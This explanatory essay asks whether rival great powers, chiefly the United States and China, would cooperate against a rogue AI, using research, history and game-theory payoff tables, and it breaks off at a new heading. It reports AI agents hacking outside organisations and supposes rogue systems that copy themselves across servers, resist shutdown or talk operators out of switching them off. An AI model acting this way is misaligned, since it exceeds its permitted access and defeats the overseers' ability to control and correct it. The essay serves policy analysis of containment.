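# Would rival great powers cooperate against a shared AI threat?

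## What cooperation against a rogue AI would involve

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of any person, company or state. Researchers have not yet documented one that threatened a whole country. If one appeared and copies of it ran on computers around the world, the great powers (states able to affect security worldwide) would have much of the ability to stop it. Some of them treat each other as their main adversaries. The United States and China matter most, because they lead the world in AI and compete fiercely to dominate it. Each may be unable to end such an emergency alone, and nobody knows whether they would help each other.

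A rogue AI is a less remote possibility than it was. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, both disclosed that AI models they were developing internally had hacked outside organisations' systems, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Both companies could still pause training, and did, so neither was dealing with a fully rogue AI.

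### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI results from loss of control, which occurs when developers or governments can no longer correct, contain or shut down a system. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, similarly calls a system rogue if it is responsible for a loss-of-control event. Saying that a system has aims does not imply that it is conscious. It means only that the system steers towards outcomes that nobody told it to pursue, such as gaining computing power or staying switched on, and changes course when people get in its way.

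Published definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a fairly low bar. Its definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a loose enough definition would also include a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails.

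That last paper also includes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that sorts incidents into three bands. A "deviation" causes harm too small to have national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. Cooperation between governments is useful almost entirely in the bounded band, because a developer can usually handle a deviation by itself and coordination cannot help once the loss of control is permanent.

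People could also lose control without any rogue AI, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes this passive loss of control from the active kind, in which AI systems undermine control measures to pursue their own goals. Passive loss of control is a serious worry, but there is no particular moment when a government would call a rival for help.

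A rogue AI also differs from an AI that a state or criminal gang uses as a weapon, even though all of them might break into the same power grid by the same method. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) distinguishes people who intentionally use AI to do harm from AI systems that themselves do the harm. Other governments can threaten or bargain with a state that uses AI as a weapon, and police can arrest gang members if the country sheltering them agrees, but a rogue AI has no government or people behind it to threaten, bargain with or arrest.

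Who counts as a partner depends on who launched the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which analysts and current and former American officials played the president's senior security advisers during a vast cyberattack of unknown origin. If China had launched it, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had launched it, the players wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They judged that the United States could not prepare to fight China and collaborate closely with it at the same time.

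Real cases could be less clear-cut than the exercise. A military hacking program might escape its operators, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that someone could release a highly autonomous system on purpose. Either would count as a rogue AI once nobody could control it, but the country it came from would still face blame.

### Why one government might not be enough

Suppose an AI system being tested at a company in California copies itself onto servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and the Chinese province of Guizhou. The US government can go to the company and to the owner of the Virginia servers, and it can ask Germany, an ally, to deal with the Frankfurt copy. But it has no authority in Guizhou, and if American agencies broke into the servers there to delete the copy, China would see this as a cyberattack on its infrastructure. Gruetzemacher writes that responding to a system that has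 spread worldwide requires either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty.

Vermeer looked for a way round this by asking what the United States could do alone, worldwide and at short notice. The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes far above the ground, and the pulse sends a surge of voltage through wires and circuits below. One explosion produces strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, while the power grids that people depend on might fail. Above all, without communication beforehand and some credible signal of intent, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

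Another option is to shut down the internet. The network has so many redundant routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would also cut off essential services. The last option is a specialised AI that hunts the rogue one, or that multiplies across networks and competes with it for computing resources. Vermeer regards such tools as speculative, and one of them might itself escape control. The paper concludes that unilateral action at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and recommends coordination before any crisis.

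One government or company may well be able to handle an incident alone in its early stages. Gruetzemacher describes a window in which a capable system has left its developer's control but still depends on a few identifiable computers and networks. If the system is detected quickly, international cooperation might therefore be unnecessary.

A rogue AI would become an international problem largely because it could copy itself and keep running, but the evidence for this ability is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of the properties that would make loss of control possible. It rated the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", and the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies of replication reached opposite conclusions. The grades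 measure the quality of the evidence, not the probability of either outcome. They cover systems available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Five levels of joint response

A joint response is any action that two or more governments take against the same rogue AI. It can range from leaving the other side alone while it deals with the AI to running a combined operation. The table shows five levels of joint response in the invented case.

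| Level | Joint response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not exploiting the other's emergency | China makes no move against Taiwan while American military networks are offline |
| 2 | Warning the other | Washington tells Beijing that a copy may be running in Guizhou |
| 3 | Sharing technical evidence | American engineers describe the traces by which Chinese engineers can recognise a copy |
| 4 | Shutting down or isolating systems at the same time, each on its own territory | Both governments disconnect certain data centres at an agreed hour |
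| 5 | Operating together | A single American and Chinese team hunts for copies in the networks of both countries |

Restraint (level 1) requires no disclosure or even conversation between the rivals. It does require trust from the country in trouble, which must decide how many people it can spare from watching its rival. Players in the RAND exercises showed little of this trust. They worried about opportunistic aggression by China and other states, and asked for ways to deter it while the United States dealt with the attack. A rival government may also be content to do nothing if it thinks it could benefit from the other country's trouble. Jackson, who writes mostly about smaller and more frequent AI accidents, argues that countries that withstand them better could overtake those that adopted advanced AI first.

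Sending a warning (level 2) is somewhat embarrassing and risky for a government. It has to admit that a company or laboratory on its soil has lost control of a system, and it reveals to an adversary that its attention and perhaps its networks are under strain. The receiver has to believe that the warning isn't a trick to make it switch off its own computers. Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing that was already in place when the crisis began. The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone", and in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

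Rival governments with a hotline would still have to decide when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, even within one country. One modest remedy comes from the European Union's code of practice, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), this principle encourages companies to share information quickly. A similar understanding between rival governments would make it easier for them to use the hotline.

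Sharing technical evidence (level 3) could expose valuable secrets. Traces of the rogue system's activity would help the other side find copies of it and might reveal little that is sensitive. A list of the software flaws it used to break in would help more, but would also be useful to an attacker. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would reveal the most, since whoever holds them can run the system and build on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that cooperation can improve a rival's capabilities and expose sensitive information.

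Sharing works best when the useful information can be separated from the secret information. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without compromising the weapons. The traces left by a rogue AI may not be as easy to separate from secrets. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on one of the July 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That would be useful practice, but officials describing a past incident have weeks to decide what to leave out, while in an emergency they would have hours.

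Simultaneous shutdown (level 4) keeps foreigners out of each country's systems, which may make it look easier than it is. Gruetzemacher recommends negotiating protocols in advance for shutdowns in several jurisdictions at once, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices collapse. Automatic breakers suit accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. Against a system that adapts and resists, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each with political authorisation. Two governments facing a rogue AI would therefore have to make the same disruptive decision at about the same time.

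Each country would also have to believe that the other had disconnected. If only one did, copies of the AI would survive abroad and that country would have crippled its own data centres for nothing. To prove it had disconnected, a country would have to reveal which facilities matter and whether they are running. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verification and shared protocols may be among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. Each country would also need assurance that the other would not reconnect too early, since that could undo the work of both. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities lift containment before they have neutralised the system, they are back where they began.

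A government can promise a shutdown in good faith and then be unable to carry it out. Players in the RAND exercises thought the American government would struggle to shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls even at home, because it would need help from the companies that make and run them.

Bucknall and colleagues call it "coordination" when parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" when they pursue it jointly. A simultaneous shutdown is coordination, while operating together (level 5) is collaboration and requires access to each other's networks, some form of shared command, and a look at each other's hacking tools. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which involved two close allies and no emergency. They also warn that joint work can give one party the chance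 to plant a backdoor in whatever the two build. Vermeer's hunter AI would raise this fear most directly, since each country would have to run a program in its own networks that the other had helped to write.

Some levels of cooperation don't require the ones below them. For example, two governments that had each found the rogue AI independently could coordinate a shutdown without exchanging evidence. But the higher levels do require restraint, because a general who expects an attack will not agree to take networks offline.

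### Responding to a rogue AI and preventing one

Governments can also cooperate to prevent a rogue AI from arising, through common rules, testing before release, or slower development. Much of the public argument about the United States and China concerns this kind of cooperation. The Center for American Progress, for example, mainly wants the two countries to discuss "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately moderating the speed of the most advanced AI development. Its proposed red phone would be useful if pacing had failed or had never begun.

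Cooperation against a rogue AI would involve rival governments responding together once a system was loose. This includes using communication channels and shutdown protocols agreed years ahead, because they are meant for that emergency. Treaties to slow AI are relevant only where they would change what governments could do in that emergency.

Vermeer might object that effort should go first to preventing the emergency, because the countermeasures are so weak. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) accepts that prevention should keep its priority, but argues that even prevention that is 99 per cent reliable would be unlikely to contain every failure. AI companies' safety policies nevertheless concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate when it fails. Nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, by contrast, have commitments to notify others,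 compatible procedures, and permanent forums.

Cooperating on prevention would require a rival to give up some advantage while the danger is still a forecast. By the time a response is needed, the damage may already be visible, but the rival would have far less time to help and might not be certain who or what is responsible.

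## The view that a common threat would bring rivals together

The optimistic view is that a rogue AI would be frightening enough to make rival governments cooperate, even if they went on disliking each other. The AI would endanger every government, governments put their own survival first, and acting together would improve each one's odds. This argument assumes only that governments are selfish and well informed, not that they are generous or care about humanity.

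### Who holds this view

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued for years that a common threat would bring rivals together. In a 2023 interview, he compared an AI takeover to a nuclear war, which everybody loses, and thought that the United States and China should be able to agree because "we're all in the same boat" (BigDATAwire, *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says*, 2023). But he had refused to sign a petition to pause AI development because he expected Chinese researchers to carry on regardless. He was optimistic about cooperation only on dangers that threaten both countries equally.

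Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, report that Hinton told them in Shanghai that countries cooperate when their interests are aligned, that no country wants AI to take over, and that any country that found a way to prevent this would happily share it. But he also said that people could not simply switch off an AI much smarter than themselves, because it would talk its operators out of doing so. If he is right, joint action after an AI escaped would not improve anyone's odds. His argument therefore supports sharing research beforehand better than it supports a joint response. A joint response makes sense only if the AI is dangerous enough to frighten both governments but still weak enough to beat.

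Thomas Greminger (2026), who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate, as it did over the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. Those dangers mostly developed over years, so diplomats had time to negotiate. Wong (2026) goes further in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, writing that existential risks leave humanity "no choice but to come together". But he illustrates this with two science-fiction films and calls himself only cautiously hopeful.

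Some Chinese commentators combine this argument with criticism of the United States. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, traces Cold War arms control to a shared interest in preventing annihilation, and points out that AI agents that exceed their permissions are dangerous whichever country's company made them. It also accuses Washington of treating China's technical progress as a threat in itself.

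The best-known version of the argument is about aliens. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. About two weeks later, Reagan told pupils at a Maryland high school that he had privately told Gorbachev how easily they would forget their differences if another species threatened the Earth. According to the American notes of a dinner at the summit, he said much the same about aliens arriving on Halley's Comet. Gorbachev confirmed the private exchange in a 1987 speech, adding that it was early to worry about such an invasion. More than twenty years later, he remembered Reagan asking whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. He recalled saying yes, and Reagan promising the same.

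The remark is genuine, although its exact wording is uncertain. It is weak evidence of what either man would have done, because a promise to help against imaginary invaders required nothing of them. At the same summit, they failed to settle their dispute over Reagan's planned missile defences in space.

### Balance-of-threat theory and the alliance against Germany

The American political scientist Stephen Walt stated the idea more carefully in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). His balance-of-threat theory holds that states usually ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. He judged threat by a state's total power, nearness, ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. The theory explains why Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, after 1945. The Soviet Union was much closer and looked more aggressive.

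Walt wrote about states, but his criteria fit a rogue AI fairly well. Its power would depend on the computers and money it controlled. Copies in a country's own networks would make it an extremely close threat. Its intentions would be hard to read, although continued attacks on hospitals and power grids would strongly suggest that it was hostile.

The rival also scores highly on all four criteria, so on Walt's theory a shared danger would unite rivals only if each government feared the AI more than it feared the other government. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked Chinese progress as the chief danger. He was speaking in peacetime about economic and technological competition, and a real emergency might have changed his mind quickly, but his view at the time was some way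 from the one that cooperation would require.

Ideological enemies can work together for years if a threat is bad enough. The standard example is the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The Soviet government was committed to the overthrow of capitalism, and Britain and the United States had both sent troops against it during the Russian civil war. Yet from 1941 the three countries fought the same enemy, and the United States shipped the Soviets enormous quantities of trucks, food and aircraft.

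However, the alliance formed very late. Britain and France tried and failed to reach an agreement with Moscow in the summer of 1939, and in August Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler instead. For almost two years the Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain while Germany conquered most of Western Europe. In the spring of 1941 Stalin dismissed many warnings that Germany was about to invade, including one from Winston Churchill, partly because he suspected the British of trying to drag him into their war. The alliance began only after the invasion in June. The United States entered the war in December, after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it.

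The American-Soviet alliance also ended quickly. Germany surrendered in May 1945. By March 1947 President Truman was promising to support countries that resisted communism, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Soviet spies had been stealing American atomic secrets even while the two countries were allies. Rival governments fighting a rogue AI would know they could be adversaries again soon after defeating it, so each would have a reason to keep secrets from the other while they fought it.

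The Soviet Union could recover from its late start because it had vast territory to retreat across and allies who were already fighting. Governments that waited as long to respond to a rogue AI might not be able to recover.

### The stag hunt

Game theory shows how a greater danger could make up for a lack of trust. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone goes hungry. Either might therefore chase a hare for fear that the other will.

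Suppose the American and Chinese governments must each decide whether to join a simultaneous shutdown of data centres or hold back and keep theirs running. The table gives one government's payoffs. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| This government's choice | The other joins | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 | 0 |
| Hold back | 6 | 4 |

If both governments join the shutdown, they defeat the AI. If only one joins, the shutdown fails and that government bears the losses from it. A government that holds back keeps its computers and its defenses against its rival, but the AI remains at large.

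Let *p* be the probability that the other government joins. On average, joining is worth 10*p* and holding back is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Joining is better if 10*p* is greater than 4 + 2*p*, so each government should join only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to join.

If the AI is much more dangerous, a government that holds back has less left to protect, so the 6 becomes 3 and the 4 becomes 1. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2*p*, and joining is the better choice if *p* exceeds 12.5 per cent. A government could think its rival would probably hold back and still be right to join. The optimists' best argument is that fear of the AI can partly replace trust between rivals.

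This result depends on the payoff from joint action staying at 10. A more dangerous AI might also be harder to beat, even for two governments working together. If that lowers the payoff to 5, the threshold rises again to about 33 per cent. If a government could gain more than the joint payoff by leaving its rival to act alone, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is better whatever the other does.

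Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same game, which they call a "trust dilemma", to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Those who want the United States to build it before China argue that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a race would be disastrous even for the leader. The rival would have strong reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people in the winning country would hold power that no court or parliament could check. So both countries should prefer that neither builds it, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

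In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds off alone gets 0. (Their printed table fits this argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these payoffs, a state should hold off if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than about 11 per cent. They infer that even far from perfect checks on compliance could be good enough.

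This argument is about the race to build superintelligence, and it shouldn't be applied directly to an emergency. In the race, a state cooperates by not building superintelligence, and its rival can check by looking for enormous new data centres over months or years. In an emergency, a state would have to make a sacrifice within hours. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. That is fair in a reply to people who assume the same, but in an emergency, much of the doubt is about whether governments would understand their situation.

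They also show that putting survival first doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens everyone. It also thinks that if it doesn't build superintelligence, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders regard these outcomes as equally bad, they will build it because that carries the lower risk. By the same reasoning, a government facing a rogue AI might refuse to shut down its networks because it thought it was more likely to be destroyed by a Chinese or American attack than by the AI.

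### Whether both countries fear losing control

Scientists and officials in both countries have voiced this fear. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements on extreme risks from AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, a principal architect of China's internet censorship, warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

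The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that loss of control could become possible within a few years. Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions unintended problems in controlling frontier AI. The statement most relevant to a joint response came from a 2023 meeting of leading scientists from China and Western countries. They recommended setting red lines and immediately shutting down every copy of any AI system that crossed them, and they wanted governments to cooperate in keeping the ability to do this.

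Wasil and Durgin were looking for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection does not measure how common the fear is. They also had access only to public statements.

China's leaders have since raised the subject themselves. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). In July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that Xi also called for warning and emergency response systems. In the same speech he objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, a familiar Chinese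 complaint about American policy.

China's ruling party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has its own reason to fear AI it cannot control. In Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that Beijing would have an incentive not to build uncontrollable AI even if the United States did not exist, because losing control is the last thing it wants. This is one of the better reasons for optimism because it doesn't depend on Chinese leaders accepting forecasts of human extinction. A rogue AI that only broke through censorship would alarm them too.

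But that also makes Chinese statements about "controllable" AI harder to interpret. Wasil and Durgin note that the standards committee that warned of self-copying models also listed content inciting the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks. A Chinese official who talks about control may mean control over what a chatbot tells people, and an American official would not regard subversive chatbot output as a common threat.

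American leaders have been less consistent. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks the two countries must talk directly about dangers that include a powerful AI with aims its creators never intended, but he still wants the United States to keep its lead (Sullivan, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). Bessent, who had ranked Chinese progress first in June, spoke in November of shared risks and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" that month but added that "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. None of this shows that either government has settled on the view that a rogue AI would be a worse enemy than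 the other country.

### Seeing the danger in time

The weakest premise, which optimists usually leave unstated, is that both governments would recognise the danger in time to do something about it.

Even developers can be slow to notice what their own systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A government would usually learn later than the developer, and a foreign government later still.

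The American government had no settled system for hearing about such incidents in October 2026. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force that Trump set up that month, named incident reporting as a central priority, and the task force had 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* also quotes him telling companies whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is a sensible rule about liability, but it could also encourage officials to treat the first signs of a rogue AI as a problem for one company to fix.

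Two well-informed governments might still disagree about how serious the signs were. Sullivan observes that some people regard AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. He writes that governments basically knew what they were dealing with when it came to nuclear weapons. Evidence of an AI copying itself between servers could look like the start of a catastrophe to one government and a software fault to the other. They might also disagree about whether an AI or a hostile state was behind an attack.

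Each government must also believe the other has recognised the danger. If Washington is convinced but expects Beijing to dismiss its warning as a trick, it will put a low value on *p* and may hold back. Beijing might be equally convinced and hold back for the same reason. Stalin's reaction to Churchill's warning suggests this can happen even when the warning is true and the danger is mortal.

Delay also changes the payoffs. In its first days, a rogue AI might look like an ordinary hacking incident. Governments would then face something like the first version of the stag hunt, in which each joins only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to join. Visible devastation would frighten them into acting on worse odds of the other joining, but by then the AI might have spread so far that joint action was much less likely to work. Rivals would be least willing to trust each other early on,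 when Gruetzemacher expects containment to be easiest.

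## The view that rivalry would stall joint action

Pessimists can accept that both governments would recognise a rogue AI in time and put survival first, and still expect joint action to stall. Their reasons come mostly from research on trade, alliances and arms races. A government might refuse to help because its rival would benefit more, wait for the rival to do the work, mistake the rival's precautions for preparations for war, or accept an offer from the AI itself.

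### When the rival would gain more

Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that governments care about relative gains, what they gain compared with a rival. No world authority protects a state from its partners, and a partner that gains more may later use that advantage against it. A government may therefore turn down a deal that would leave it better off. American export controls on advanced chips follow this reasoning, since the United States gives up sales to keep China behind.

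In the earlier stag hunt, a government got 10 if both countries joined the shutdown of data centres, and 6 if it held back while the other joined. Suppose it now gets 12 for holding back while the other joins.

| This government's choice | The other joins | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 | 0 |
| Hold back | 12 | 4 |

If *p* is again the probability that the other government joins, joining is worth 10*p* on average and holding back is worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 8*p*. Holding back is better by 4 − 2*p*, which is never less than 2. So even a government that is certain its rival will join does better by holding back. Both governments reason this way, and each ends up with 4 when it could have had 10, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

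What diplomacy can achieve depends on whether the governments face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains that a stag hunt has one equilibrium with cooperation and one without, while a prisoner's dilemma has only the one without. Two governments in a stag hunt can therefore reach the better outcome by reassuring each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma reassurance doesn't help unless the payoffs also change, for example by punishing a government that doesn't cooperate.

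Grieco expressed his theory as U = V − *k*(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. In the original stag hunt, a government that held back alone got 6 while its rival got 0. If *k* is 1, that 6 becomes 12, as in the table, and the payoff for joining alone falls from 0 to −6, which makes joining even less attractive. Holding back alone becomes more attractive than joint success whenever *k* is above two-thirds.

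Such payoffs are realistic if the AI harms one country first. If it had crippled American ports and banks but hardly touched China, the Chinese government could watch its main rival weaken, and might expect to deal with the AI later from a stronger position. The payoffs are also realistic if one side hopes to capture the AI. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Andreas Kluth quotes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, was about ordinary competition. But a leader who believes it might rather capture a working copy of a very capable escaped AI to study than join an operation to delete every copy.

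The best reply is that a worse threat leaves less to gain by holding back. In the more dangerous stag hunt, a government that held back got only 3 if the other joined and 1 if it didn't. With *k* at 1, that 3 becomes 6, which is still less than the 10 for joint success, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But each government must think the other is more than 50 per cent likely to join, whereas 12.5 per cent was enough when neither cared about relative gains. With these invented numbers, fear of the rival cancels all the benefit that the optimists got from fear of the AI.

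Sharing the danger may also discourage some kinds of cheating but not others. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models an agreement to slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most mental work. A state is partly deterred from cheating if it expects to suffer from the catastrophe it risks. Cheating to reach AGI first is harder to deter, and deterring it requires the other side to be able to detect it. In an emergency, a government that feared the AI might likewise disconnect its data centres in good faith but secretly keep a copy of the AI.

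*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker about the race. In its model, the prospect of a worse disaster does not make a country more reluctant to deploy AGI. Waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely, because the country's rival will deploy anyway, so the severity of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting preserves the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. A rogue AI emergency could resemble either case. A greater danger gives a government more reason to act if it thinks its own shutdown would help defeat the AI, but not if it is sure that its rival will leave copies running.

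### Waiting for the other to pay

Governments sometimes leave others to resist a common threat, which political scientists call buck-passing. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked why European powers rushed to support their allies in 1914 but in the 1930s each hoped that somebody else would stop Hitler. They argued that leaders had changed their minds about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In 1914 leaders expected quick offensives and thought they couldn't risk letting an ally fall. By the 1930s the French and British expected defenders to hold out for a long time, so waiting seemed fairly safe.

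A government that trusted its own network defences would have the same reason to wait. China's government already filters its internet links with the rest of the world and can restrict them, so it might well believe it could keep an American AI out.

Passing the buck makes sense only if the other country could succeed alone. In the table above it couldn't, because a government that joined alone got 0. Suppose instead that one country could contain the AI by itself, but with heavy losses, so that joining alone is worth 5. Each government would now rather hold back if the other joins (12 against 10) and join if the other holds back (5 against 4). This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

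Chicken has two equilibria in which one player gives way to the other, but the game doesn't determine which one. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these numbers, each government then acts a third of the time, so in four cases out of nine neither acts, although either would have done better acting alone than letting the AI spread.

Such a standoff is most likely early on, when one country might still be able to contain the system alone. Beijing could say that an American company built the AI, so Americans should bear the burden of stopping it. Washington would presumably say the same about a Chinese-built AI.

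In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Randall Schweller argued that domestic politics often keeps states from responding to obvious dangers. Leaders may disagree about the threat or be too busy fighting each other, society may be divided, or the government may fear that it will fall if it demands sacrifices. A shutdown of data centres would raise all these difficulties. It would hurt companies and voters immediately, and if it worked, many of them would never see the disaster it had prevented.

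Gradual threats make delay easier. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the United States could expand its AI projects so gradually that China never has a clear occasion to intervene. A rogue AI that took over a few more servers each week might give officials the same excuse to wait.

The reply to Christensen and Snyder is that they were writing about a Europe with several great powers. If only two countries have the means to stop a rogue AI, neither can expect a third to stop it for them. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could manage the risks of AGI misuse alone, including crises triggered by autonomous agents. Leaders who accepted this would see little point in waiting for the other country to act. Schweller's argument is harder to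 answer. A visible attack can end political arguments overnight, as Pearl Harbor did in the United States, but a government that needs such an attack before it acts will have missed the best time to contain the AI.

### When precautions look like an attack

Even two governments that wanted to cooperate could frighten each other. The security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms or acts in response. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Abraham, Kavner and Moon use it to explain arms races in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and note that the problem is worst when states can't tell offensive and defensive capabilities apart.

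If American commanders believed a rogue AI had entered their networks, they would probably disconnect military systems from the internet and switch to backup communications. Because the AI might have tampered with the computers that warn of a missile attack, they might also raise the alert level of their nuclear forces. A country about to launch a cyberattack or a first strike would do many of the same things, to protect itself from retaliation. Chinese officers would see the preparations and might raise their own alert level. The Americans would see that in turn, and both sides could reach the brink of war without either wanting one.

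Offering help also risks exposing intelligence sources. If Washington tells Beijing that a copy of the AI is running on a server in Guizhou, it reveals that American intelligence can see what runs on that server. China would probably close off this access and look for other breaches. An intelligence agency that has spent years getting into Chinese networks might prefer to say nothing, or to send a warning too vague to use.

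Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when a state could defend itself in ways that looked different from preparing to attack. Governments facing a rogue AI could make some of their defences look less threatening, for example by announcing disconnections before making them and keeping bombers on the ground while military networks were down. Shutting down AI data centres might even reassure rivals, because it would reduce a country's own ability to launch cyberattacks.

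The other side would have to know how to interpret these signals, which would be hard to teach during an emergency. RAND expects both governments to want to avoid a war that starts by miscalculation, but thinks reducing the risk will take deliberate diplomacy. The security dilemma is still probably the easiest of the pessimists' problems to reduce, because each government only needs to learn beforehand what the other's precautions would look like. Neither has to care less about its rival's gains or pay for something it would rather leave to others.

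### A rogue AI that bargains

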